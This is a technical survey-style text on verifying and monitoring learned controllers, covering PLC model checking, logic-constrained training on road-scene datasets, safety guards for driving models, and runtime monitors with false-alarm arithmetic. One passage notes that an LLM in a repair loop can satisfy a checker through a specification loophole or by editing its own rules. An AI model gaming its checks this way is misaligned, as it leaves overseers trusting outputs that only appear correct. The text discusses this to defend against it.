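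Real programs have too many states to list. Ten 16-bit integers alone have $2^{160}$ combinations. Checkers such as *ESBMC-PLC+* therefore combine the program and the negated rule into one large formula and use a solver to search for values that satisfy it. If no such values exist, no run covered by the formula breaks the rule.

A bounded check covers only runs up to a fixed length, say 1,000 scans. If the program counts scans in a 16-bit integer, the counter overflows after 32,767 scans, or about five and a half minutes at 10 ms per scan, and the check would miss the overflow. To cover runs of any length, the checker has to show that the rule holds at the start and that no scan can break it, as the 16 cases did for the cooling program.

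### Why the generator can stay untrusted

If the checker accepts only programs that obey the rule, the guarantee holds even when the language model that wrote them is error-prone, biased or malicious. A better model simply needs fewer attempts to produce an accepted program. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being correct, five attempts produce at least one correct program 83% of the time. LLM4PLC's 72% is likewise a measure of usefulness, provided that nobody installs the programs that fail. Zheng and colleagues recommend, as a general design principle, that engineers use such models as assistants and independently check their outputs wherever correctness can be specified formally.

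The argument fails if the checker is unsound, because the quality of the generator and the number of retries then matter a great deal. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one faulty program in 1,000. If the generator is right 30% of the time, about one accepted program in 430 is faulty. If it is right only 1% of the time, the checker receives many more faulty programs for each correct one, and about one accepted program in 11 is faulty.

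Gaps in the specification have a similar effect. The line `C := TRUE;` satisfies the cooling rule because it keeps the cooling open all the time, including when the reactor is hot. The engineer needs a second rule, for instance that pressing reset shuts the cooling when both readings are low. A repair loop runs until a program passes, so it is quite likely to find such a loophole if the intended solution is harder to write. For the same reason, the language model must not be able to edit the rules it has to satisfy. The checker also misses errors in translating a requirement into logic, since it checks the program only against the translation.

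The checker usually analyses the source code, but the PLC runs the output of the manufacturer's compiler. Manufacturers use different dialects of Structured Text, and compilers can have bugs. If the compiler handles integer overflow differently from the checker, a property proved for the source code may not hold on the controller. Similarly, a property proved for a neural network using real numbers may not hold when the network runs in floating point. Researchers have written precise mathematical definitions of Structured Text, such as K-ST (2023), which let engineers compare a compiler's behaviour with a fixed reference.

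Even with a perfect compiler, the cooling proof applies only between the controller's input and output terminals. It covers every combination of $A$, $B$ and $R$, including those nobody thought to test, but it assumes that $A$ and $B$ are true when the reactor is hot, that the scan runs often enough, and that water flows when $C$ is true. A model checker can include the plant if a model of the tank, the valve and the heat of reaction is added to the program, but the result then depends on that model, as a shield's guarantee does.

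## Experiments on models trained or filtered with logical rules

A proof that an output obeys a rule does not show how accurate the corrected output is or how often the rule blocks something harmless. Researchers measure both by running the same task with no rules, with rules in the training loss, and with rules enforced on the output. Many of these comparisons use road scenes instead of factories, but an industrial system would use the same kinds of losses and corrections.

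### Road scenes with logical rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides 243 rules for 22 videos filmed from a car in Oxford, each about eight minutes long. A detector draws a box around each road user or traffic light and assigns it labels from a set of 41, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "pavement". Most of the rules forbid two labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others link an action to the road users that can perform it, so anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

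Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions, and all six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. Most of the violations were probably missing labels, though. A box with no labels breaks two rules, because every box needs a label for a road user or traffic light and nearly every box needs one for location. Most predictions broke about two rules, and the share with a violation rose to 99% at a higher confidence threshold for assigning labels. Accuracy did not reliably predict compliance, since one of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than a less accurate one.

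The researchers then added the rules in two ways. First, they added each rule to the loss as a fuzzy-logic penalty, using three kinds of fuzzy logic and three penalty weights. Second, they applied a solver to the output, which searched for the permitted combination of labels that required the smallest total change, giving more weight to changing a label if the detector was usually right about it and confident in this case. The table gives results for three of the six detectors, with the Łukasiewicz version of the loss. The scores are mean average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

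| Version | Predictions that break a rule | I3D | RCGRU | SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | More than 90% | 30.12 | 30.78 | 28.79 |
| Rules in the loss | No significant reduction | 31.03 | 31.78 | 28.47 |
| Rules enforced on the output | None | 30.15 | 30.78 | 28.86 |
| Both | None | 31.21 | 31.81 | 28.56 |

In these three detectors, the penalty changed accuracy by a point or less and had almost no effect on violations. The largest penalty weight never gave the best accuracy. Enforcement removed every violation, took about a millisecond at most, and barely changed accuracy. These scores slightly favour the versions with rules, because the paper reports the best of several weights or thresholds for them, while the baseline had neither to tune.

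The solver's method of choosing corrections affected accuracy, which fell for all six detectors when the solver changed as few labels as possible. Suppose a detector gives a light a score of 0.9 for red and 0.55 for green. Removing either label resolves the contradiction with one change, so minimising changes does not determine which to remove. The weighted method removes green, the lower-scoring label, if the detector is equally reliable for both colours. If the light is actually green, the corrected output obeys the rule but is wrong.

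The rules depended on the test data. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept a rule only if every human label in the whole dataset obeyed it, so enforcing the rules on that dataset could never exclude the right answer. On a new road, enforcement could rule out a correct answer. For example, a deer crossing in front of the car would violate the rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross. The team also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the car at once, because some of the human labels violated it by mistake.

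*ROAD-Waymo* (Khan, Teeti and colleagues, 2024), a larger successor, instead revised such mistaken labels to satisfy the rules. It labelled 198,000 video frames from several American cities and adapted the earlier rules into a set of 251. A program checked the labels against the rules, and annotators revised the ones it flagged until no violations remained. This took four rounds and corrected the labels of 6,276 tracked road users, about 12% of the total. The rules improved the data, but they again shaped the test, since the program could not flag a wrong label that obeyed every rule.

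Khan and colleagues added the rules to the training loss but did not enforce them on the output. With a Gödel loss, in which "A and B" is only as true as the less true of the two, the test score rose from 15.72 to 16.89 for locations and from 19.61 to 19.96 for agents (road users and traffic lights), but fell from 16.00 to 15.66 for actions. Training took about 2.75 times as long. They suggest that the method also reduces the risk of predictions that violate safety requirements, but they report no violation rate. In *ROAD-R*, accuracy improved without a significant drop in violations.

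The two datasets could be used for a demanding test of the rules under changed conditions. A detector trained on videos from Oxford scored 5.25 for agents on the American videos, compared with 15.42 for one trained on American videos. Khan and colleagues ran this comparison only without rules, so it does not show whether rules help when the scenery changes.

Adding logical rules to the loss function may help more when labels are scarce. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), Gödel losses have improved mean average precision by up to 3.95% with only 20% of the data labelled. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) studies such losses using the *ROAD-R* rules.

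### Which logic to put in the loss

The penalties in *ROAD-R* may have had little effect on violations because of a general flaw in penalties or because of the fuzzy logics used to define them. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) tested several ways of turning logic into a loss and found that the penalty's weight was hard to tune and strongly affected the results.

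Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic designed for training. Suppose that an output must obey two rules, and that the penalties for breaking them are 3 and 1. Gödel logic counts only the worse of the two, so the combined penalty is 3 and training ignores the second rule until the first has caught up. The new logic uses a smooth version of the maximum:

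$$\frac{1}{p}\ln\!\left(e^{3p} + e^{p}\right)$$

With $p = 1$ this is about 3.13. Reducing the first penalty slightly has 88% of the effect that reducing both equally would have, and reducing the second has the other 12%, so training works on both rules at once. A larger $p$ brings the result closer to the plain maximum. However, stating the same rule twice changes the loss (with $p = 1$, it adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69). By an earlier theorem, no way of combining two numbers can have all three of these properties: repeating a rule leaves the loss unchanged, every rule gets a training signal, and the grouping of the rules doesn't matter.

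For each training image, the method searches nearby images for one that breaks the rule badly, and trains on that one. After training, the neural-network verifier Marabou tries to prove that the rule holds for every image within a small distance of each test image. This is a much stricter measure than counting violations on the test images themselves.

| Rule and image set | No rules | Best earlier logic | New logic |
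|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes do not upset the classification, handwritten digits or clothing | 0% | At most 10.4% ± 21.6 | 46.0% ± 23.2 (digits), 23.2% ± 9.6 (clothing) |
| No confusion between footwear and other clothing | Not among the headline figures | 31.0% ± 19.0 | 97.4% ± 2.7 |

The fuzzy logics also scored 0% in the first row. So the choice of logic, not just the use of a penalty, can determine whether training with rules reduces violations. Results varied widely, though, and even the best method left more than half of the digit images without a proof. The tests used small standard image sets and the same formula for training and verification, so neither step would have revealed a mistake in the formula.

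### A guard on a trained driving model

Overcaution can cause delays only when a model's corrected output controls something, unlike the output of a model that labels recorded video. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield-like guard that changes a trained driving model's steering and speed commands to the nearest permitted ones. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed.

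The red-light rule, for example, uses the highest speed from which the car can still stop before the line. For a car that can brake at $a$ metres per second squared, with $d$ metres left, that speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$. With $a = 4$ and $d = 18$, it is 12 m/s. If the car is doing 14 m/s, the guard divides the 2 m/s excess by a fixed scaling speed, here 4 m/s, which gives 0.5. The car must then brake at half strength or more, whatever the driving model proposed. When the detector is unsure that the light is red, the guard applies a weaker limit.

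The test used 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, with three runs of each. Both routes in a pair have the same road and hazard, but one has objects and layouts from the model's training and the other has unfamiliar ones. The driving score in the table measures progress along the route, reduced for each infraction.

| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
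|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. In 300 runs, the drop in vehicle collisions would be from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On a second benchmark, whose scenarios the model already handled well, the guard lowered the rate of clean completion from 99.0% to 94.8%.

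Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score hardly changed on unfamiliar routes because it wrongly treats a stalled route and a crash as comparable. Their objection is reasonable for a car that waits at a kerb. But some of the timeouts occurred when the model had planned a path into the oncoming lane and the guard, with no permitted way forward, stopped the car. The simulator records this as a delay, although the stopped car might be hit on a real road.

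The rules in this study were more independent of the test than those in *ROAD-R*, since they come from general formulas for stopping distance and cornering. However, the comparison was less controlled, because the scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, whereas the team ran the guarded version itself. Differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the change. The guard also gets most of its information from the driving model's perception, although it uses radar to catch solid objects that the camera does not recognise.

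### Rules engines, smart grids and digital twins

Studies closer to industry are less informative about safety, mostly because of what they measure. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that set up engineering simulations, such as the airflow around an aircraft. Before an important action reaches a tool, a rules engine checks its units, ranges, preconditions and any hard limits, using a logic solver where several limits interact. Depending on the rule, a violation blocks the action, starts a fallback or is referred to a person. For example, the engine could catch an altitude given in feet where the simulation requires metres.

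To measure the engine's contribution, the developers switched it off and let the system generate computational grids for 312 aircraft surfaces. A good grid must capture the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface where the speed changes quickly. The capture score fell from 98% to 85%. Switching off a learned component that represents the state of the task lowered the score by 23 points, and switching off learned planning lowered it by 18, so the rules helped less than either learned part. The test used an older grid generator than the system uses now.

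This is a rare measurement of what a rules engine adds to a working set of agents. However, a bad grid wastes computing time without harming anyone, and the score doesn't count how many forbidden actions the engine stopped. Grosvenor and colleagues also plan to use the engine in a small nuclear reactor, where it would reject any control command predicted to push the fuel temperature over its limit. Parts of that application are still research targets, and the 13-point difference in grid quality is not evidence that the engine would keep a reactor within its limits.

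For power grids, *Adaptive Neuro-Symbolic Intelligence Framework for Interpretable Real-Time Decision Making in Smart Grids* (Alsaadi, Mohsin and Almaalie, 2026) combines a penalty in the loss with a projection of the output. One of its rules switches a transformer to cooling mode when its temperature passes a critical limit, whatever the network predicts. The projection takes less than 5 milliseconds per decision. The test used 5,000 samples of pressure, temperature, flow rate, efficiency and vibration.

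The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper gives two sets of results. Its abstract reports 97.72% accuracy against 95% for a network without rules, while its results section reports 95% against 87%. It is also unclear whether the outputs always comply with the rules. The paper describes them as strictly satisfying the rules, but it also plots compliance scores that differ between two kinds of rule and rise over time. If the projection worked as described, compliance after it would always be 100%, so either the scores come from before the projection or the projection does not fully enforce the rules. The paper gives no violation rate that would show which explanation is correct.

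The smart-grid system builds on a framework for digital twins, which are software copies of a plant that follow its sensor readings. In *ANSR-DT*, Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 5,000 synthetic samples, and it detected events with a peak accuracy of 99.5%. Their system then extracted 14 rules from the network, keeping those with high enough confidence. Such rules can help an operator understand what the network has learned, but they are poor safeguards. If the network has wrongly learned that strong vibration is harmless at low temperature, a rule extracted from it will contain the same mistake.

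Perfect rules are also of limited use when the system has trouble interpreting its inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sequences of 10 to 25 steps, with three images of sound recordings at each step. The models had to classify each sequence by whether it obeyed a rule about the order of events. One version had the correct rules built in, and the other learned everything from 800 training sequences. A random guess would be right half the time.

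| Rule | Accuracy with built-in rules | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| After event R, condition P is never true again | 63% | 50% |
| Every P leads to an S at some later time | 71% | 59% |
| Between Q and R, every P leads to an S before R | 52% | 50% |

Models with built-in rules did almost no better than guessing on the last rule, which is the closest to a requirement such as "every alarm leads to a shutdown before the next batch". The models recognised about 80% of individual images in every task. If errors are independent, they get all three images in a step right only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and a sequence has at least ten steps. But Lorello and colleagues attribute most of the loss in performance to a later stage, which tracks progress through the rule and memorised the training sequences instead of learning a general pattern.

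### Where the results agree and conflict

In both the road-scene and driving studies, enforcing a rule was more dependable than training with it, but the drawbacks differed. In *ROAD-R*, enforcement with weighted corrections barely reduced accuracy. In the driving simulator, enforcement caused delays on nearly every kind of route, and the benefits outweighed the delays only on unfamiliar ones. This is because a needless label correction affects only one box in one frame, whereas a needless brake command delays everything that follows. Needless corrections to an industrial controller's commands would cause similar delays, and a guard that slows production every few minutes gives operators a reason to switch it off.

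The experiments gave conflicting results on whether adding a penalty for rule violations to the training loss reduces them. The penalty made no significant difference in *ROAD-R*, but it raised the verified share from 0% to 46% in an experiment on handwritten digits. The digit experiment used a different logic and trained on the worst nearby inputs that a search could find. Either difference could explain the better result. Testing the digit experiment's logic on the *ROAD-R* rules, with and without the search, would separate their effects.

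The time a correction takes is seldom an obstacle. A delay of 1 to 5 milliseconds is negligible for a reactor whose temperature changes over seconds. The 29 milliseconds that Pal and Li's layer needed in their simulated cooling plant would be too slow for a machine controller with a 10-millisecond cycle, but not for most chemical processes.

These experiments used recorded video, image sets, stored or synthetic sensor data, and simulators, and none controlled a physical machine. Only the driving study counted harmful events, and all of its collisions were simulated. It was also the only one to test enforced rules in deliberately unfamiliar scenes, where the guard produced a net increase in completed routes. The studies include no comparable figures for a reactor with an ageing valve or a robot cell full of steam, where the readings that the rules depend on would get worse at the same time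 as the learned controller.

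## Detecting violations while the system runs

A runtime monitor needs only a stream of readings, not access to the inside of a learned component, so it can catch some of the failures that proofs and tests miss. It is useful only if its alarms come while there is still time to act and false alarms are rare enough that operators don't switch it off.

### From a rule to a monitor

A temporal-logic rule describes a whole run, which may never end, but a monitor only has the record so far. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts. The monitor outputs "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the record obeys the rule, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The first two verdicts never change as the record grows, because every continuation of the longer record is also a continuation of the shorter one.

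For the reactor's rule, $\mathbf{G}\,(T \le 150)$, the verdict stays undecided until the temperature exceeds 150 °C and is "violated" from then on. It never becomes "satisfied", because a later reading could always break the rule.

The robot cell's rule, $\mathbf{G}\,(P \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\, S)$, gives the arm half a second to stop when a person is in the zone. At ten samples a second, its monitor needs seven states: idle, five waiting states and "violated". A sample with a person present and the arm moving takes the monitor from idle to the first waiting state. Each further sample with the arm moving advances it one state, and any sample with the arm stopped returns it to idle. The sixth consecutive sample with the arm moving comes half a second after the first and takes the monitor to "violated", which it never leaves.

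Without the deadline, the rule becomes $\mathbf{G}\,(P \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,S)$, and no finite record is enough to decide it. A moving arm might still stop later, and an arm at rest might later start and never stop again. Bollig calls a property monitorable if every record has some continuation that leads to a final verdict, so this rule is not monitorable. Neither is any rule that requires something to happen infinitely often. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Adding a deadline usually makes such a rule monitorable, as when "operators keep testing the emergency pump forever" becomes "operators test the pump at least every 30 days".

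A monitor that includes a model of the plant can report a violation before it occurs, though the early verdict is only as reliable as the model. With the reactor model described earlier, the monitor can output "violated" as soon as the reactor leaves the shield's safe set. At 149 °C with the cooling valve closed, for example, that is one step before the temperature crosses the limit.

### How close the system is to a violation

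Signal temporal logic also gives each rule a margin, a number that is positive when the rule holds and negative when it does not. For $T \le 150$, the margin is $150 - T$. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ takes the lowest margin over its time range, and $\mathbf{F}$ takes the highest.

Suppose the reactor also has a recovery rule. After any reading above 149 °C, some reading within the next 2 s must be 148 °C or lower. As a logical formula, this is $\mathbf{G}\,\big((T \le 149) \lor \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(T \le 148)\big)$. The table shows the results of both rules for five readings taken one second apart.

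| Time (s) | Temperature (°C) | $150 - T$ | $149 - T$ | Highest $148 - T$ from now to 2 s ahead | Recovery margin: larger of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 148.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 149.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 148.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| 4 | 147.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | at least 0.8 | at least 1.8 |

Each rule's margin is the lowest value in its column, which is 0.5 °C for the temperature limit and 0.8 °C for the recovery rule. Every reading could have been up to 0.5 °C too low without hiding a breach of the temperature limit. If the thermometer can read up to 2 °C too low, the alarm should therefore sound whenever that margin falls below 2 °C.

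The margin for the temperature limit does not include the temperature rise still to come. At 149 °C with the valve closed, the margin is 1 °C, which looks safe, but the barrier function $h$ from the earlier proof is −1.25 °C.

### Watching inputs, outputs and assumptions

A monitor can observe the learned component's inputs, its outputs, or the conditions that a proof assumes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, build monitors at several of these points for a camera-based aircraft landing system, in which a network has to find the runway in each image.

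Their first monitor checks the operating conditions. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite navigation, and compares them with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and its roll within 10 degrees. Because such a monitor is a short list of rules, engineers can verify it like ordinary software.

The second is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. It measures the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any of the four lies at the extremes of the training data. If each check rejected 1% of normal images, the four together could reject up to 4%.

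The third monitor stores the ranges of the network's internal values during correct runway detections, and rejects any detection whose values fall outside those ranges. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check of whether the internal values contain the features that the network needs for its answer.

Each monitor misses some problems that the others may detect. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and other defects to 2,212 test images without altering the recorded flight position, and the first monitor cannot detect any of those changes. Checks on whether sensors and software are working are narrower still. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot that picks up the wrong cup may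 trigger no system-health alarm.

### Testing a proof's assumption during the run

The reactor's monitor could test the shield's model by comparing each temperature with the model's prediction. This is harder when the plant behaves randomly, because one surprising reading proves little. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the evidence over a run.

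Their barrier $B$ runs in the opposite direction to $h$. It is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of $B$. But if $B$ is a network trained on data, the condition on its expected value may fail where data were scarce or after the plant has changed.

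The monitor keeps a score $M$ that starts at 1 and changes at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le 1/B_t$$

The monitor must fix the stake $\lambda_t$ before the next reading arrives. As long as the condition on $B$ holds, the expected score cannot grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm sounds at a score of 20, and the probability of a false alarm during a run is at most 5%, even though the monitor checks at every step.

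The stake affects how much the monitor detects. At the largest permitted stake, the score is $B$ divided by its starting value. A run that starts at $B = 0.2$ would not trigger the alarm until $B$ reached 4, though it may have left the safe set when $B$ reached 1. Cao and colleagues instead raise the stake after recent rises in $B$ and drop it to zero after recent falls. They tested both versions on a system where added noise had invalidated the certificate. The adaptive stake gave alarm rates above 5% from 79.9% of starting states, compared with 17.9% for the largest stake.

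The monitor was also tested on a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways push. In 180 faulty runs, the arm left its workspace 83 times without the monitor and 19 times with the monitor set to lock the brakes on an alarm. No fault-free run raised an alarm. These results used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which weakens the guarantee on false alarms from at most 10% of runs to at most about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left its workspace 40 times.

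### Predicting a violation

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a forecast into a bound with a known error rate. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses it to predict whether a run will later break a rule. A trained network forecasts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes the margin $\hat\rho$ by which the run would satisfy the rule if the forecast were exact. The monitor then subtracts an allowance $C$ for forecasts that are too optimistic.

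To find $C$, engineers take $k$ past runs that they did not use for training. For each run they calculate the predicted margin minus the actual one, and they sort the results from smallest to largest. $C$ is the result in position

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where $\delta$ is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. The actual margin $\rho$ of a new run then satisfies

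$$\Pr\,(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the $k$ old runs and the new one are equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the sorted list, so the chance that it is among the lowest $p$ is at least $p/(k+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. The argument holds however accurate the network is, although a poor forecaster produces a large $C$ and many alarms. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the runs are independent and come from the same source, which implies exchangeability.

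With 99 past reactor runs and $\delta = 0.05$, $C$ is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 °C and the forecast gives a margin of 2.5 °C, the lower bound on the actual margin is 0.7 °C. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the lower bound is zero or less.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared obeyed the rule. They also tried bounding the error of each of the 200 future altitudes separately. This shows which part of a rule is at risk, but it requires dividing $\delta$ by 200. Since $p$ must not exceed $k$, it therefore needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for a single bound at the same $\delta$.

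The 95% is an average over all runs. If the bound held in 99% of ordinary batches and 59% of start-ups, and a tenth of runs were start-ups, the average would still be 95%. The method also limits cleared but unsafe runs as a share of all runs, not of cleared runs. If the monitor cleared only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could break the rule and that limit would still hold.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a plant. Catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and engineers retrain controllers, so next month's runs do not come from the same distribution as last month's. The alarms can also break the assumption if they change how operators run the plant, because calibration runs from before the monitor was installed then no longer represent how it now operates.

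### Detection rates, false alarms and delays

Much of the newest work monitors vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a learned monitor that keeps training after deployment with a frozen copy. The two performed equally well just after conditions changed. As results from further runs came in, the updated monitor did better, giving the failed run the higher risk score in 85.0% of failure–success pairs, compared with 75.5% for the frozen one. False alarms stayed near the target of 10% of successful runs. This approach suits frequent failures such as dropped objects, but a plant may never have enough runaways for a monitor to learn from.

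In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulation to measure whether acting on an alarm improves the outcome. They saved the state of a robot arm every few steps and restarted it from the saved states 128,340 times. Each time, they either let the controller continue or first ran a fixed recovery script that backed the arm away. One controller failed 66 of 481 tasks. In 32 of those failures, neither response had an acceptable chance of success from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm could only have ended the attempt sooner.

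They also calculated the false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting costs as much as it saves:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot d \cdot \frac{s}{c}$$

A monitor that watched for lack of progress detected 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each detection saved time worth 0.09 restarts, while each false alarm wasted time worth 1.24 restarts. Given how often runs failed, the monitor would have saved time overall only if it raised false alarms in fewer than 1.01% of successful runs, but it raised them in 7.25%. A rule that stopped every run at step 168 wasted less time than the monitor.

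Those losses come from wasted time, since every failure in the study was a time-out. If the benefit of each detection were ten times the loss from a false alarm, as it might be on a machine that can injure someone, the break-even rate for this monitor would exceed 100%. The time-outs also distort accuracy scores. All failures lasted exactly 220 steps, so a score based only on the number of steps separated them perfectly from successes.

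Simulators can also overstate a monitor's performance in other ways. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 anomaly detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium-cooling facility. Blakely added artificial disturbances, built in the same way, to both and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. On the simulator, conventional statistical detectors caught every case of six of the seven disturbances. On the facility's recordings, detection rates fell unevenly and were lowest for neural detectors. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a simulator can help an engineer choose a detector but not predict how often it will catch disturbances in a real plant.

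The table gives results for three monitors whose studies counted both detections and false alarms.

| Monitor | Setting | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | Simulated robot arm | 87.9% | 7.25% of successful runs | Average alarm at step 133 of 220 |
| *RoboMonitor* (2026) | Real robot packing reels | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | 180–200 ms per check |
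| FAME, by Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures* | Simulated driving | 29 of 31 | None in 100 normal runs | Not reported |

The packing robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures its monitor detected and completed 35 of 40 trials. However, the total delay includes more than the time per check, because a failure can begin well before its signs are clear. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) timed alarms from the moment a failure began, as judged by a language model. One established learned monitor raised its alarms late on average in three of four settings, and in one of these the delay was 27% of the run.

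FAME is a framework for detecting silent failures, in which a model gives a confident wrong answer and nothing else in the system reports a fault. Engineers write a rule about the model's outputs in signal temporal logic, and a tool turns it into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang's rule required any object labelled as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 normal driving scenes and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

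In one of the hard scenes, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because an object it was tracking had vanished at close range. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must not be labelled "statue". A simulator can apply this rule because it stores what each object really is, but a car on the road would need a second source of information.

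The rule raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scene at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang had tuned the rule on normal and difficult data to avoid false alarms, so it could raise more on other roads.

### The time budget

An alarm prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

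where the right-hand side is the time from the first measurable sign to the harm.

Suppose the robot cell's camera takes ten images a second, so a person who enters the monitored zone may go unseen for up to 0.1 s. The check takes 0.2 s, as on the packing robot, switching to the stop command takes 0.05 s, and the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, for a total of 0.85 s. If the zone begins 1.5 m from the arm and people move at up to 1.6 m/s, a person can reach the arm in 0.94 s, so the monitor is fast enough by 0.09 s. Waiting for one more image to confirm the detection would add at least 0.1 s and make the monitor too slow.

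In the reactor, computing time hardly matters. Suppose the temperature climbs by 0.5 °C per second after a loss of cooling. The thermometer sits in a thick sleeve and lags by 8 s, the monitor needs 5 s of readings to reach a verdict, and the emergency valve takes 2 s to open. The temperature rises by 7.5 °C in those 15 s, and perhaps another 3 °C before the cooling takes effect. To stay within a 150 °C limit, the alarm must come at 139.5 °C or below, so a trip at 140 °C would be slightly too late. A thinner sleeve would reduce the delay far more than a faster computer would.

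Every term on the left has to be a worst case, because an average delay can hide the dangerous cases. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, the alarm came at step 154, and without a monitor the same fault took the arm out of its workspace at step 206. In other runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the score could reach the threshold. Bollig describes systems in which a fault always shows eventually but can take arbitrarily long to do so. A monitor for such a fault is logically correct but cannot guarantee detection within any time budget.

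### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour. If 1% of checks on a healthy system give a false alarm, and each alarm stops the machine, that is

$$3{,}600 \times 0.01 = 36$$

false stops an hour. Even Blakely's budget of 0.1% would allow 3.6 an hour at this rate of checking. To have only one false stop a week, the rate must be below about 1.7 in a million checks. If a real violation occurs once a month, the 1% monitor produces roughly 26,000 false alarms for each real one, and operators will have stopped responding long before it comes.

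Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false stops, but by less when errors cluster, as they do with the robot cell's unclear camera images. It also weakens detection. If each check independently detects a real violation 90% of the time, the first three checks all detect it only 73% of the time.

Cao and colleagues' monitor limits false alarms per run rather than per check, so it can check hundreds of times in a run and still give a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. But a robot that completes 20 runs an hour could then stop for a false alarm once an hour on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5% would mean dividing the per-run limit $\alpha$ by 1,000, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000 and delays genuine alarms.

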